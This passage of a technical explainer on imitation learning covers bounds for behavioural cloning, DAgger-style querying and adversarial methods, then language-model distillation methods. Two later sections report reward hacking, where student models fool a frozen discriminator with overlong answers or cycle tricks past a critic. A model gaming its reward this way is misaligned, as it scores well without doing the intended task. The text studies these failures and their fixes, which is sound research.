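With R = 1, B = 1,024 and δ = 0.05, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 850 demonstrations. Doubling the number of policies adds only about 55, because B appears inside a logarithm.

T does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 point for finishing a lap, R is 1 however long the lap is, and the bound stays the same. If every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to T, as described earlier.

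In the BeamRider test described earlier, longer runs even reduced the scaled gap slightly. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because a longer demonstration contains more state-action pairs. They also found that squared error worked about as well as log loss on Walker2d, so the choice of loss mattered less in that experiment than it does in the proof.

A small example shows why querying the expert cannot improve on this bound in general. Suppose each run starts in one of two states and stays there for all T steps. One run in N starts in the rarer state. The learner has two candidate policies, which differ only in that state, and each wrong action there adds 1 to the learner's loss.

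After N runs, the chance that the rare state has never come up is about 37%, in which case the learner has to guess. A wrong guess adds T to the gap whenever the rare state appears, so the expected gap is about 0.37 × ½ × T/N, or 0.18T/N. Having an expert answer every query doesn't help, because the learner reaches the rare state no more often than the expert does.

Deliberate exploration can get around this in special cases. In an example they call somewhat contrived, Foster and colleagues add a state that reveals which policy the expert follows. A learner that visits this state on purpose needs only a few runs, but nothing leads the expert or DAgger to go there.

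Experts that sometimes act at random are harder to copy, because the main term in the bound becomes √(σ² log B / N), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the return and is at most R². In the worst case, reducing the gap to 1% of R takes about 10,000 × log B demonstrations, compared with 100 × log B for an expert that never acts at random. Expert queries cannot remove this difference either.

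The worst case arises only when random choices have large consequences. If T and R are both 1,000 and no single choice changes the expected return by more than 10, σ² is at most 10² × 1,000 = 100,000. That is a tenth of R², so the number of demonstrations required falls by a factor of ten.

### Counting single labels

In the example with the rare state, a demonstration that starts there contains T copies of the same label, and one would have been enough. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, therefore count labelled states instead of whole runs. Their algorithm, Stagger, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per rollout:

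1. Run the current policy.
2. Pick one state from the run at random.
3. Query the expert about that state.
4. Update the policy before the next run.

After N labels, the final policy picks one of the N intermediate policies at random at the start of each run. Its gap is at most about

μT log B / N,

if the expert never acts at random and the class contains the expert's policy.

The main idea of the proof is easiest to see when every candidate policy is deterministic. All B candidates start with equal weight, and at each step the learner draws one with probability proportional to its weight and takes its action. A label from the expert rules out every candidate that would have acted differently. If those candidates hold 30% of the weight, the learner has a 30% chance of a mistake in that state, and the label removes that 30% of the weight.

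No label can rule out the expert's own policy, so at least 1/B of the original weight always remains. The probabilities of a mistake, summed over all N rounds, therefore cannot exceed log B. The average error rate is at most (log B)/N, plus a term for random variation in sampling. Substituting this rate for ε in DAgger's bound, μTε, bounds the performance gap between the learner and the expert.

To compare this with cloning, let one query cost as much as C recorded state-action pairs. The budget for N labels would buy CN pairs, or CN/T demonstrations, for which cloning's bound is about RT log B / (CN). Stagger's bound is lower if

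C < R/μ.

With R = 1,000 and μ = 10, Stagger has the better bound as long as a query costs less than 100 recorded pairs. For example, if T = 1,000, B = 1,024 (so log B is 6.9) and the target gap is 10, then, ignoring constant factors, cloning needs 690 demonstrations, or 690,000 pairs, and Stagger needs 6,900 labels. If each label costs as much as three pairs, Stagger's labels cost as much as 20,700 pairs.

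The ratio between these figures is more useful than the figures themselves. For example, a network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ policies, so log B is about 22,000. The same calculation gives over two million demonstrations for cloning, far more than networks of that size need in practice.

Stagger loses its advantage in tasks like Cliff, where μ is as large as R. It would keep the advantage only if a query cost less than one recorded pair, but Li and Zhang assume that a query costs at least as much.

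They also do not count environment steps. The 6,900 labels in the example require 6,900 runs, or up to 6.9 million steps. At the kart's five steps a second, 6.9 million steps would take 16 days of driving, or about half as long if each run stops at the state chosen for labelling. The expert would need less than four hours to provide the labels at a rate of one every two seconds.

Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots, Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, with trained programs as the experts. When one label was counted as equal to one recorded pair, Stagger did better than cloning and varied less between training runs. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, Stagger seemed worthwhile even when each label was counted as three recorded pairs.

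These reductions are much smaller than the factor of 100 in the example, and some of them may not come from querying. Cloning used pairs in order along each recorded run, so its first 1,000 pairs came from a single run, while each of Stagger's labels came from a different run. Cloning from pairs spread over many demonstrations would have been a stronger baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous actions like the robots'.

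### Starting from recordings

Most projects have some recordings before anyone starts answering queries. Warm-Stagger, also by Li and Zhang, discards every candidate policy that disagrees with a demonstration, then runs Stagger on the rest. Its guarantee is the better of Stagger's bound, calculated with the number of remaining candidates, and cloning's bound with a logarithm that can be up to T times larger. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove the extra factor.

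Combining the two sources can also work much better than either alone. In Li and Zhang's example, which resembles a mountain road, the expert normally drives along the edge of a cliff, where any mistake is fatal, and occasionally drifts onto a safe slope and returns. A mistake on the slope leads to a rest area, where a learner that does not know the way out stays for the rest of the run.

Cloning has no example of leaving the rest area, because the expert never enters it. It can succeed only by learning what to do in nearly every state on the slope, so that it never ends up in the rest area. Stagger begins with a poor policy that keeps driving off the cliff, so it gathers labels along the road slowly. Warm-Stagger learns the road from the recordings and then needs only a few queries to learn how to leave the rest area.

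With S states, the labeling effort is roughly S + C for Warm-Stagger, and at least TS for cloning and TSC for Stagger. If S = 1,000, T = 100 and C = 2, these come to about 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 respectively, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a simulation with 200 road states and 1,000 slope states, Warm-Stagger had a clear lead with 800 recorded pairs. With only 200, the learner still had to explore the road first.

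The results were less dramatic in the robot tests, where Li and Zhang spent an eighth, a quarter or half of the labelling budget on recordings. When a query cost the same as a recorded pair, Warm-Stagger did about as well as Stagger, and better on Ant. When a query cost twice as much, Warm-Stagger with a suitable share of recordings had the best results on the four tasks. Someone with only one budget would have to choose that share in advance.

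### What the adversarial methods need

For adversarial methods, the proofs concern how many demonstrations and practice runs the learner needs. The early proofs cover *tabular* problems, where the learner keeps a separate entry for every state. *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2021) compares several such methods with its own, MB-TAIL. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the table with combinations of k features. OPT-AIL and MB-AIL, Li and colleagues' method that practises in a learned model, allow more general functions.

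The table gives the number of demonstrations and practice runs that are enough for a gap of ε, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes a run's total reward is at most 1, so ε = 0.01 means a gap of 1% of the maximum. S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Bᵣ, Bₘ and B_Q are the numbers of candidate reward functions, environment models and value functions.

The symbol σ² denotes the variance of the total reward between runs, and σ_E² denotes that variance for the expert's runs. The number d measures how much varied experience the learner needs before it can predict the rest, though its definition differs slightly between proofs.

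| Method | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, tabular | TS/ε | 0 |
| Cloning with log loss, expert not random | log B / ε | 0 |
| Cloning with log loss, random expert | σ_E² log B / ε² | 0 |
| OAL, tabular | S/ε² | T²S²A/ε² |
| MB-TAIL, tabular, expert not random | √T × S/ε | TS²A/ε² |
| OGAP, k features | Tk²/ε² | T²k³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | log Bᵣ / ε² | T²d log(BᵣB_Q) / ε² |
| MB-AIL | σ_E² log Bᵣ / ε² | σ²d log Bₘ / ε² |
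| Dually Regularized AIL | proportional to 1/ε | proportional to 1/ε |

The last row uses a different definition of the gap, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

The table has no row for DAgger because Nived Rajaraman and others proved in 2020 that it needs as much expert data as cloning in the worst tabular case, as Xu and colleagues note. Queries still help in the case mentioned earlier, when μ is small and each step has its own policy. In that case, if each step can earn up to 1 point, the number of expert-labelled runs grows with μT instead of T².

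With S = 100, A = 4, T = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 demonstrations for tabular cloning and 10,000 for both OAL and MB-TAIL. OAL also needs 40 billion practice runs, while MB-TAIL needs 400 million. At ε = 0.01, OAL needs a million demonstrations, as many as cloning, and MB-TAIL needs 100,000. These are worst-case guarantees for small problems, and real tasks usually need far fewer demonstrations and runs.

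MB-TAIL needs fewer demonstrations because it learns how the environment behaves before it imitates the expert. Suppose a gust of wind pushes the car left or right with equal probability, and the recordings already show how the expert responds to each. Ten demonstrations might contain seven gusts to the left and three to the right. Earlier methods would try to match the 70%, but a learner with a good model of the wind can calculate that the expert's car is pushed left half the time. MB-TAIL uses half of the demonstrations to learn the expert's actions, and counts frequencies in the other half only for paths that include states missing from the first half.

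### Why regularisation gives a faster rate

The formula for Zhou and colleagues' Dually Regularized AIL looks like a large improvement. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as many demonstrations and practice runs, even when the expert's actions are partly random. The same reduction takes a hundred times as many for OPT-AIL and, in the worst case, for MB-AIL.

The gain comes from two penalties, one of strength τ that keeps the policy near a reference policy and one of strength α on the square of the learned reward. These penalties make the objective curve around its best point, like the bottom of a bowl, so a small error worsens the objective by an amount roughly proportional to the error's square. Since sampling errors shrink as 1/√N, their effect on the objective shrinks as 1/N.

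However, the best policy under these penalties may not have the smallest ordinary imitation gap, and Zhou and colleagues state that their rates do not carry over directly to that gap. Weaker penalties would reduce the bias, but the number of practice runs in the paper's bound grows as 1/(τε) and the number of demonstrations as 1/(αε). If the penalty weights τ and α had to shrink in proportion to ε, both numbers would again grow as 1/ε². The result helps explain why regularisation makes training more efficient, but it does not show that GAIL can match an expert's return at the faster rate.

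### When practice saves demonstrations

GAIL's good scores from a handful of recordings are hard to explain with bounds that require more demonstrations than there are states. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) found an explanation for tasks where the agent can't recover from a wrong action, as when a walking robot falls. In their model, the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other good state. Every other action leads to a bad state, from which the agent can never return to a good one.

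TV-AIL minimises the total difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures at each time step. If every step can earn up to 1 point, its gap is at most about the smaller of 1 and √(S/N), whatever T is. Cloning can lose nearly all T points on the same tasks.

In a two-step version, for example, runs start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the right action leads to either state with equal probability. Both demonstrations happen to start in state 1. One stays there and the other moves to state 2.

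Cloning has no example of how to act in state 2 at the first step. If it guesses between two actions, it goes wrong in a quarter of its runs and loses both points, for a gap of 0.5. TV-AIL gets no guidance from matching at the first step either, because the total difference there is 1 whatever the learner does in state 2. But at the second step, guessing would put the learner in the bad state a quarter of the time, for a difference of 0.5, while the right action reduces the difference to 0. TV-AIL therefore chooses the right action in a situation the demonstrations don't cover.

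The gap stays around 1 instead of growing with T because only the last step has no later step to guide it. In a test with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 998.9 points and TV-AIL lost 0.7. Doubling the number of steps raised cloning's loss to 1,998.9 and left TV-AIL's at 0.7.

The results on Hopper were similar, again with one demonstration. In 100-step runs, cloning scored within 3 points of the expert and TV-AIL within 16. In 1,000-step runs, cloning scored 2,543 points below the expert and TV-AIL 33 below.

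The proof assumes that the learner already knows how the environment responds to every action. Xu and colleagues expect similar results if the learner can estimate those responses accurately through practice, but the theorem doesn't show how much practice that takes. It therefore explains how GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but not how it could use fewer environment steps.

MB-AIL's theorem quantifies Li and colleagues' argument that a reward is usually simpler to learn than a policy. Cloning has to find the expert's policy among B candidates, while MB-AIL uses the demonstrations only to choose among Bᵣ reward functions. In driving, for example, a reward for staying on the road and driving smoothly may be much shorter to describe than the right steering angle for every view of the track.

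Suppose log B = 1,000, log Bᵣ = 10 and σ_E² = 0.25, and the expert never acts at random. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, cloning's bound gives 10,000 demonstrations and MB-AIL's gives 350, which includes a smaller term, log Bᵣ / ε, that the table omits. If only one reward is possible, the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. All of this assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one.

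Li and colleagues also proved that with few demonstrations, some tasks require a number of practice runs that grows as 1/ε², whatever the method. This lower bound contains a factor of e⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of demonstrations. The factor is already below 0.00005 at ten demonstrations, so the bound is weak for projects with many recordings.

### When cloning is as good

In some tasks, including the one with the rare state, the learner stays in the same state whatever it does. If a state is missing from the recordings, the learner can't find out by practising what the expert would do there, because every action leads to the same place. Xu and colleagues proved that on a class of such tasks, TV-AIL's worst-case gap again grows in proportion to T.

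Cloning also has an advantage when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation but the environment is random. In that case, cloning needs log B / ε demonstrations, while MB-AIL's requirement still grows as 1/ε². Cloning only has to learn the expert's actions, so randomness in the environment during recording doesn't affect it much. An adversarial learner has to match how often the expert reaches each situation, which it can only estimate from the recordings.

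In the example with log B = 1,000 and log Bᵣ = 10, this gives cloning the lower bound on demonstrations once ε falls below about 0.0025. At ε = 0.001, the bound is a million demonstrations for cloning and about 2.5 million for MB-AIL. Both figures are upper bounds, so the crossing point is only a rough guide. For the fatal-mistake tasks, cloning's error bound falls below TV-AIL's only at about ST⁴ demonstrations, which is 20 trillion for a task with 20 states and 1,000 steps.

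### A learner too small to copy its expert

Most of these guarantees for cloning and DAgger assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which a small network trained to imitate a large one may be unable to do. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that querying the expert can make up for this limitation if the learner can represent the expert's *value function*, the expected return from each action if the expert then takes over.

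A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose an expert passes some obstacles on the left and others on the right, according to a complicated habit, and both sides are equally safe. A learner that copies the policy has to learn the habit, while a value function only has to assign both sides the same value.

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, learns a policy for each time step in turn, from the first to the last:

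1. Run the policy learned so far up to the current step, and query the expert about the states it reaches.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that most favours the expert's answers over the learner's current choices.
3. Make the actions that this function rates highly more likely.
4. Repeat the second and third operations many times, and average the resulting policies.

The number of queries depends on log B_Q, not on the size of the policy class. The bound is still very large because it grows as T⁵/ε⁴, or as 1/ε² if the class of value functions is convex. It proves that the approach can work but is little help in deciding how many queries to plan for.

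A learner that can represent the value function may still need many demonstrations if it cannot query the expert or practice. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method that uses recordings alone needs a number of demonstrations proportional to S/ε.

Methods that choose actions from the value function alone can fail even with unlimited recordings. For example, an expert may always turn left at a junction, although turning right is equally good for a driver who knows what to do next. A learner that assigns both turns the same value turns right half the time and reaches a road that isn't in the recordings, where the two candidate value functions favour different actions. If it guesses wrong half the time there, it loses a quarter of the reward on average. One expert query on the right-hand road would give it the correct action,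 which more recordings of left turns can't do.

In experiments, Viano and colleagues trained experts with 64 units per layer on four simple control tasks, then trained learners with between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning received ten expert runs, and DAgger and OVI each received ten rounds of labels on the learner's runs. Averaged over 50 seeds, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks at 64 units but got worse as the learner's network shrank. OVI did best overall and still performed well with 2 units. The tests used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem does not cover.

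Another test compared the two query-based methods on an artificial task with many equally good policies. DAgger gradually came to behave more like the expert, but its return improved slowly. OVI reached the expert's return much sooner, without its behaviour ever becoming more like the expert's.

GAIL falls between these cases because its learner can run trials but cannot query the expert, so the lower bound for learning from recordings alone does not apply to it. At the junction, its discriminator would distinguish the right-hand road from the places the expert goes, so the learner would be rewarded for turning left.

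Viano and colleagues also proved that, even with the exact reward, some two-step tasks require a number of trial runs proportional to S/ε, with or without queries, because the reward identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them. GAIL would therefore still need trial runs even with a perfect discriminator.

GAIL's objective is also a poor fit for a learner that is too small to copy the expert. It compares occupancy measures, so it penalises passing an obstacle on a different side from the expert even if both sides are equally safe. A small network may then use its capacity to match choices that don't affect the reward. An engineer who knows which differences are harmless might be able to fix this by removing them from the discriminator's input, for instance by including the distance to the obstacle but not the side.

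## The same choice in training language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token. A rollout is one complete answer, and T is its length in tokens. The expert is often a large *teacher* model, and the learner is a smaller *student* model that costs less to run. *Distillation* means training the student to behave like the teacher.

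*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of each token in the expert's text, given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning with log loss, and errors can compound in the same way. If the model makes a mistake early in a calculation, it writes every later line as a continuation of text unlike the expert's. Foster and colleagues' proof that cloning can avoid error that grows as T² assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which a much smaller model often can't.

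Practice is easier for language models than for robots. Adding a token to a text has a known result, so the student needs no simulator and can't crash anything. The choice of method depends mainly on what the teacher can provide.

| Access to the expert | Pattern | Feedback on the student's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | DAgger | The teacher scores every token |
| Finished text only | GAIL | A learned discriminator scores each answer |
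| A fixed file of human answers | GAIL | A learned critic compares each answer with the recorded one |

### A teacher that scores every token

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had a student model generate text, then trained it to match the teacher's token probabilities at each point in that text, a method called *on-policy distillation*. In one test, the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher, fine-tuned on school maths problems, solved 20.5% of the test problems, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. The distilled students outperformed their teacher, and those trained on their own text did best.

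The loss adds up, over all tokens, a measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities. Swift's *GKD*, the documentation of a training tool, lists two extreme choices:

forward KL = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

reverse KL = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher).

Suppose the teacher gives two good words a probability of 0.495 each and a bad word 0.01. One student gives the first good word 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. Another student gives each word a third. Forward KL is 1.59 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, so minimising it favours spreading probability across the words. Reverse KL favours the first student, at 0.63 compared with 0.91. If a student is too small to copy the teacher fully, it is usually better for it to produce one good word reliably than to produce the bad word a third of the time.

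Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses reverse KL and names DAgger as an inspiration. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes answers, and the program stores the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher reads each answer and returns the probability it would have given to the same tokens.
3. Each token's reward is log p_teacher − log p_student.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with higher rewards more likely.

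If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.9. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.47. A token's reward doesn't include the rewards of later tokens, because Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit from including them. The student therefore solves a separate problem in each state it reaches, as in DAgger. Unlike DAgger, the method trains only on the latest student's text, and the teacher scores the student's action instead of supplying its own.

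The usual objection to DAgger, that it takes too much of the expert's time, is much weaker when the expert is another language model. A person who labels a state every two seconds needs about 33 minutes for 1,000 states. A teacher model scores 1,000 tokens in one *forward pass*, a single run of the text through the network. Generating the same text takes one pass per token, but the student does that, and it needs less compute per pass. Unlike a human expert, the teacher also doesn't get tired or need to feel the controls respond.

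Its labels still have the limitation seen in Cliff, where one mistake ruins everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treats as arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

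### What the teacher's scores save

The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, compared two ways of improving a student model that had already trained on a teacher's answers. The student started at 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on results raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

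Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar test with an 8-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with recorded answers produced a score of 60%. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would have needed about two million prompts to reach 70%. Distillation took about a ninth as much computation if the recorded answers already existed, and a thirtieth if the teacher had to generate them first. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, since nobody ran the two-million-prompt version.

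The savings over reinforcement learning come from denser feedback. A grade for the final answer gives one piece of information per run, while the teacher gives one per token. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the original training. Because its training also used shorter texts and smaller batches, it took 50 to 100 times less computation. However, the copy could learn this fast only because reinforcement learning had already produced its teacher.

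The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned a model on company documents mixed with some chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

On-policy distillation has become a standard tool. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to a training framework, where it can work alone or alongside reinforcement learning. In LMSYS's first experiment, a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* places on-policy distillation within interactive imitation learning, the branch that includes DAgger. Viano and colleagues proved that working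 token by token can make OVI require exponentially less computation than earlier reward-based methods for learning chains of reasoning.

Even when a teacher model is easy to query, its answers may not help the student. The student can learn only from tokens it sometimes writes, so Thinking Machines Lab usually starts with fine-tuning, much as DAgger usually starts from demonstrations. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible thinking patterns, and that a higher-scoring teacher may still have nothing new to teach. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a paper on such failures, reports that token-by-token scoring is surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

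### A teacher that returns only text

Companies that sell access to their models often return only the finished text. Developers can then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's answers, but they can't see the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens. These probabilities can also be unavailable with an open teacher if the two models divide text into tokens differently.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, fill the gap with a discriminator, as GAIL does. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score D. For each prompt, the discriminator minimises

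−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With scores of 2 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With equal scores it is 0.69, the value for guessing. The student writes eight answers per prompt, and reinforcement learning favours those that score above the group's average. GAIL's discriminator classifies each state-action pair by itself, whereas GAD's compares two whole answers to the same prompt. Replacing this comparison with the older kind of classification lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.9.

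Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derived what an ideal discriminator of this kind would learn. Apart from a constant for each prompt, its score is

log(teacher's probability of the answer / student's probability of the answer).

This equals the sum of the token rewards in on-policy distillation. Both methods therefore target the same quantity, but on-policy distillation gets it directly from the teacher, while GAD has to estimate it from samples. GAD also provides only the total for each answer, so the student gets no signal about which token was the mistake.

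Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and about 200,000 chat prompts. GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale where 50 means as good as its own. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. Training took about 30 hours on 16 GPUs. On prompts from other sources, fine-tuning helped little or lowered scores, while GAD still raised them. Human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

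Longer answers may explain part of GAD's lead. On the main test, the grading instructions listed level of detail as a criterion, and the 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 320 after fine-tuning and 329 for the teacher. When Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two students and three other judges, GAD's average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

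### When the student fools the discriminator

*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher would be likely to behave that way. A discriminator's score doesn't guarantee this, because it is only an estimate based on the answers the discriminator was trained on.

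Ye and colleagues tested this by training a discriminator on one version of the student and then freezing it. After about 300 updates, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. Training stayed stable for thousands of updates when the discriminator kept learning. They saw no sign of reward hacking in those runs, although the longer answers suggest that some drift remained.

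A discriminator that keeps learning can also forget the student's old mistakes, as in GAIL, which lets the student repeat them. Ma and colleagues therefore take half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from fresh answers. Reusing comparisons raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD with the same amount of discriminator training. Scores improved in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these share prompts, so the results aren't independent. In one pair of runs, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% once with the pool and six times without it.

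### Doing without the contest

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a small student doesn't need adversarial training. Before training, the student answers every prompt once. SODA pairs each answer with the teacher's, which it assumes is better. After a short period of fine-tuning, it applies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer in each pair relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

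The table gives GPT-4o's scores on the main chat test, where the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Training the 7-billion-parameter student on eight GPUs took about 4 hours with SODA and about 40 hours with GAD. SODA's lead in quality is less certain than its lead in speed, because the GAD scores come from Ye and colleagues' paper rather than a new run, and small differences in set-up could explain a gap of about a point.

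Using another model's answers instead of the student's own as the worse answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score from 49.2 to 48.0. This supports DAgger's principle that a learner benefits most from having its own mistakes corrected. But replacing the old answers with fresh ones partway through training also lowered the score, to 48.5 or 47.8 depending on the timing, whereas DAgger's principle would imply an improvement. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the improved student's answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's, so it learned less from the pairs. For the same reason, they expect SODA to work less well for students nearly as capable as their teacher.

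### A fixed file of human answers

Sometimes there is no teacher to query, only a dataset of questions with good answers. This is GAIL's original setting, except that the dataset also lacks the reasoning behind the answers, so fine-tuning gives the student model no reasoning to copy.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) introduce RARO, which trains one model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers. The critic reasons about that answer and the expert's, then either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward when its chance of choosing correctly is below 55%. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. A policy that matches the expert therefore gets a steady reward instead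 of one that depends on a random guess.

| Task and student size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General maths, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the human original, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | No checker exists |

Only the poems test the method on human writing, and GPT-5 judged them. In the number puzzle, GPT-5 supplied the expert answers, and the critic can recognise a good answer by doing the sum, so it is almost an answer checker. DPO, which did very well in SODA, scored 36.9% on the maths problems, below the untrained model's 44.2%. Preference training may be enough to teach a chat style but not to develop reasoning that the recorded answers leave out.

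Reward hacking appeared here too. Without a store of old answers, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. After about 300 updates, the critic's reward fluctuated widely, and the critic ended up labelling everything a tie. This lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter student's maths score from 41.3% to 35.4%. RARO therefore takes half of the critic's examples from all past answers. That kept training stable on the maths tasks, but rewards still oscillated on poetry. Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than one with an answer checker, and RARO needed more steps.

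### Web agents that pay for each lesson

Queries become expensive again when the teacher is a commercial model and each query has it attempt a whole task. *When and What to Teach* studies a small model that operates websites and has to improve while in use. The small model attempts each task once. If it fails, GPT-4o can attempt the same task from the start, and if GPT-4o succeeds, the small model trains on the contrast between the two runs.

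GPT-4o itself failed 41 of the 125 tasks in one test, and a failed lesson costs money but teaches nothing. The program therefore looks up similar past failures and estimates how likely the teacher is to succeed:

estimate = total similarity of the failures the teacher solved / total similarity of all those found.

If three past failures have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and the teacher solved only the first, the estimate is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45. The program skips the query if the estimate is below a threshold, unless it has too few similar cases to judge. Unlike SafeDAgger's rule, which predicts whether the learner is likely to need help, this rule estimates how likely the teacher is to be able to give it.

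The program also shortens each training example. It keeps the steps the student found least likely from the teacher's run, and the steps the student is most likely to repeat from its own run. The two measures together cut teacher calls by 22.6% and training computation by 52.1% on average over two sets of tasks, with similar success overall. The results on the 125 tasks depended on the training loss. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the student with a reference model.

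| Training | Tasks solved | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successes | 29 | 95 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 87 |
| DPO, rationed | 40.5 | 65 |
| SimPO | 44.5 | 76.5 |
| SimPO, rationed | 40.5 | 63.5 |

With DPO, rationing calls to the teacher raised the number of extra tasks solved per 100 calls from 9 to 16. With SimPO, it lowered the number from 19 to 17. Switching from DPO to SimPO without rationing therefore raised the number more than rationing did with DPO.

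The teacher in this set-up also never sees the page where the student got stuck. It starts the task again from the beginning, so its run shows a route that avoids the mistake but not how to recover from it. Giving the teacher the student's half-finished task would be closer to DAgger, and might teach the student more per call to the teacher on websites where an agent can't start again.

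## Choosing a method for a given budget

Expert labels cost much less from a language model than from a pilot. Practice takes almost no work in a fast simulator but can take weeks on a robot. The right method therefore depends on the available expert and environment as well as on the algorithms. Behavioral cloning is usually the first method to try because it needs no expert queries and no practice beyond a few test runs.

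### What cloning has to show

Testing a cloned policy means measuring both its error on recordings held back from training and its results in a few dozen rollouts. If the held-out error is high, the network has not learned the recorded behaviour, and the remedy is longer training, a larger network or more recordings. Switching to another method makes sense when the held-out error is low but the rollouts still fail, and neither a larger network nor more recordings helps. The kart was such a case, since extra laps did nothing to stop it falling.

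Switching from cloning to DAgger or GAIL too early can waste money. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, trained policies to navigate small mazes from an image, then tested them on mazes with different walls. Cloning solved 2% of the new mazes, DAgger 4% and GAIL 3%. Training the cloned policy ten times longer raised its score to 34%, and a larger network reached 53%.

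A check that takes even less work, and no training, is to look up the recorded state closest to the current one and repeat the expert's action. Gavenski and Rodrigues found that this scored 3,530 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,536. If a lookup can solve a task, no other method is needed, and the task is a poor test of which method is better.

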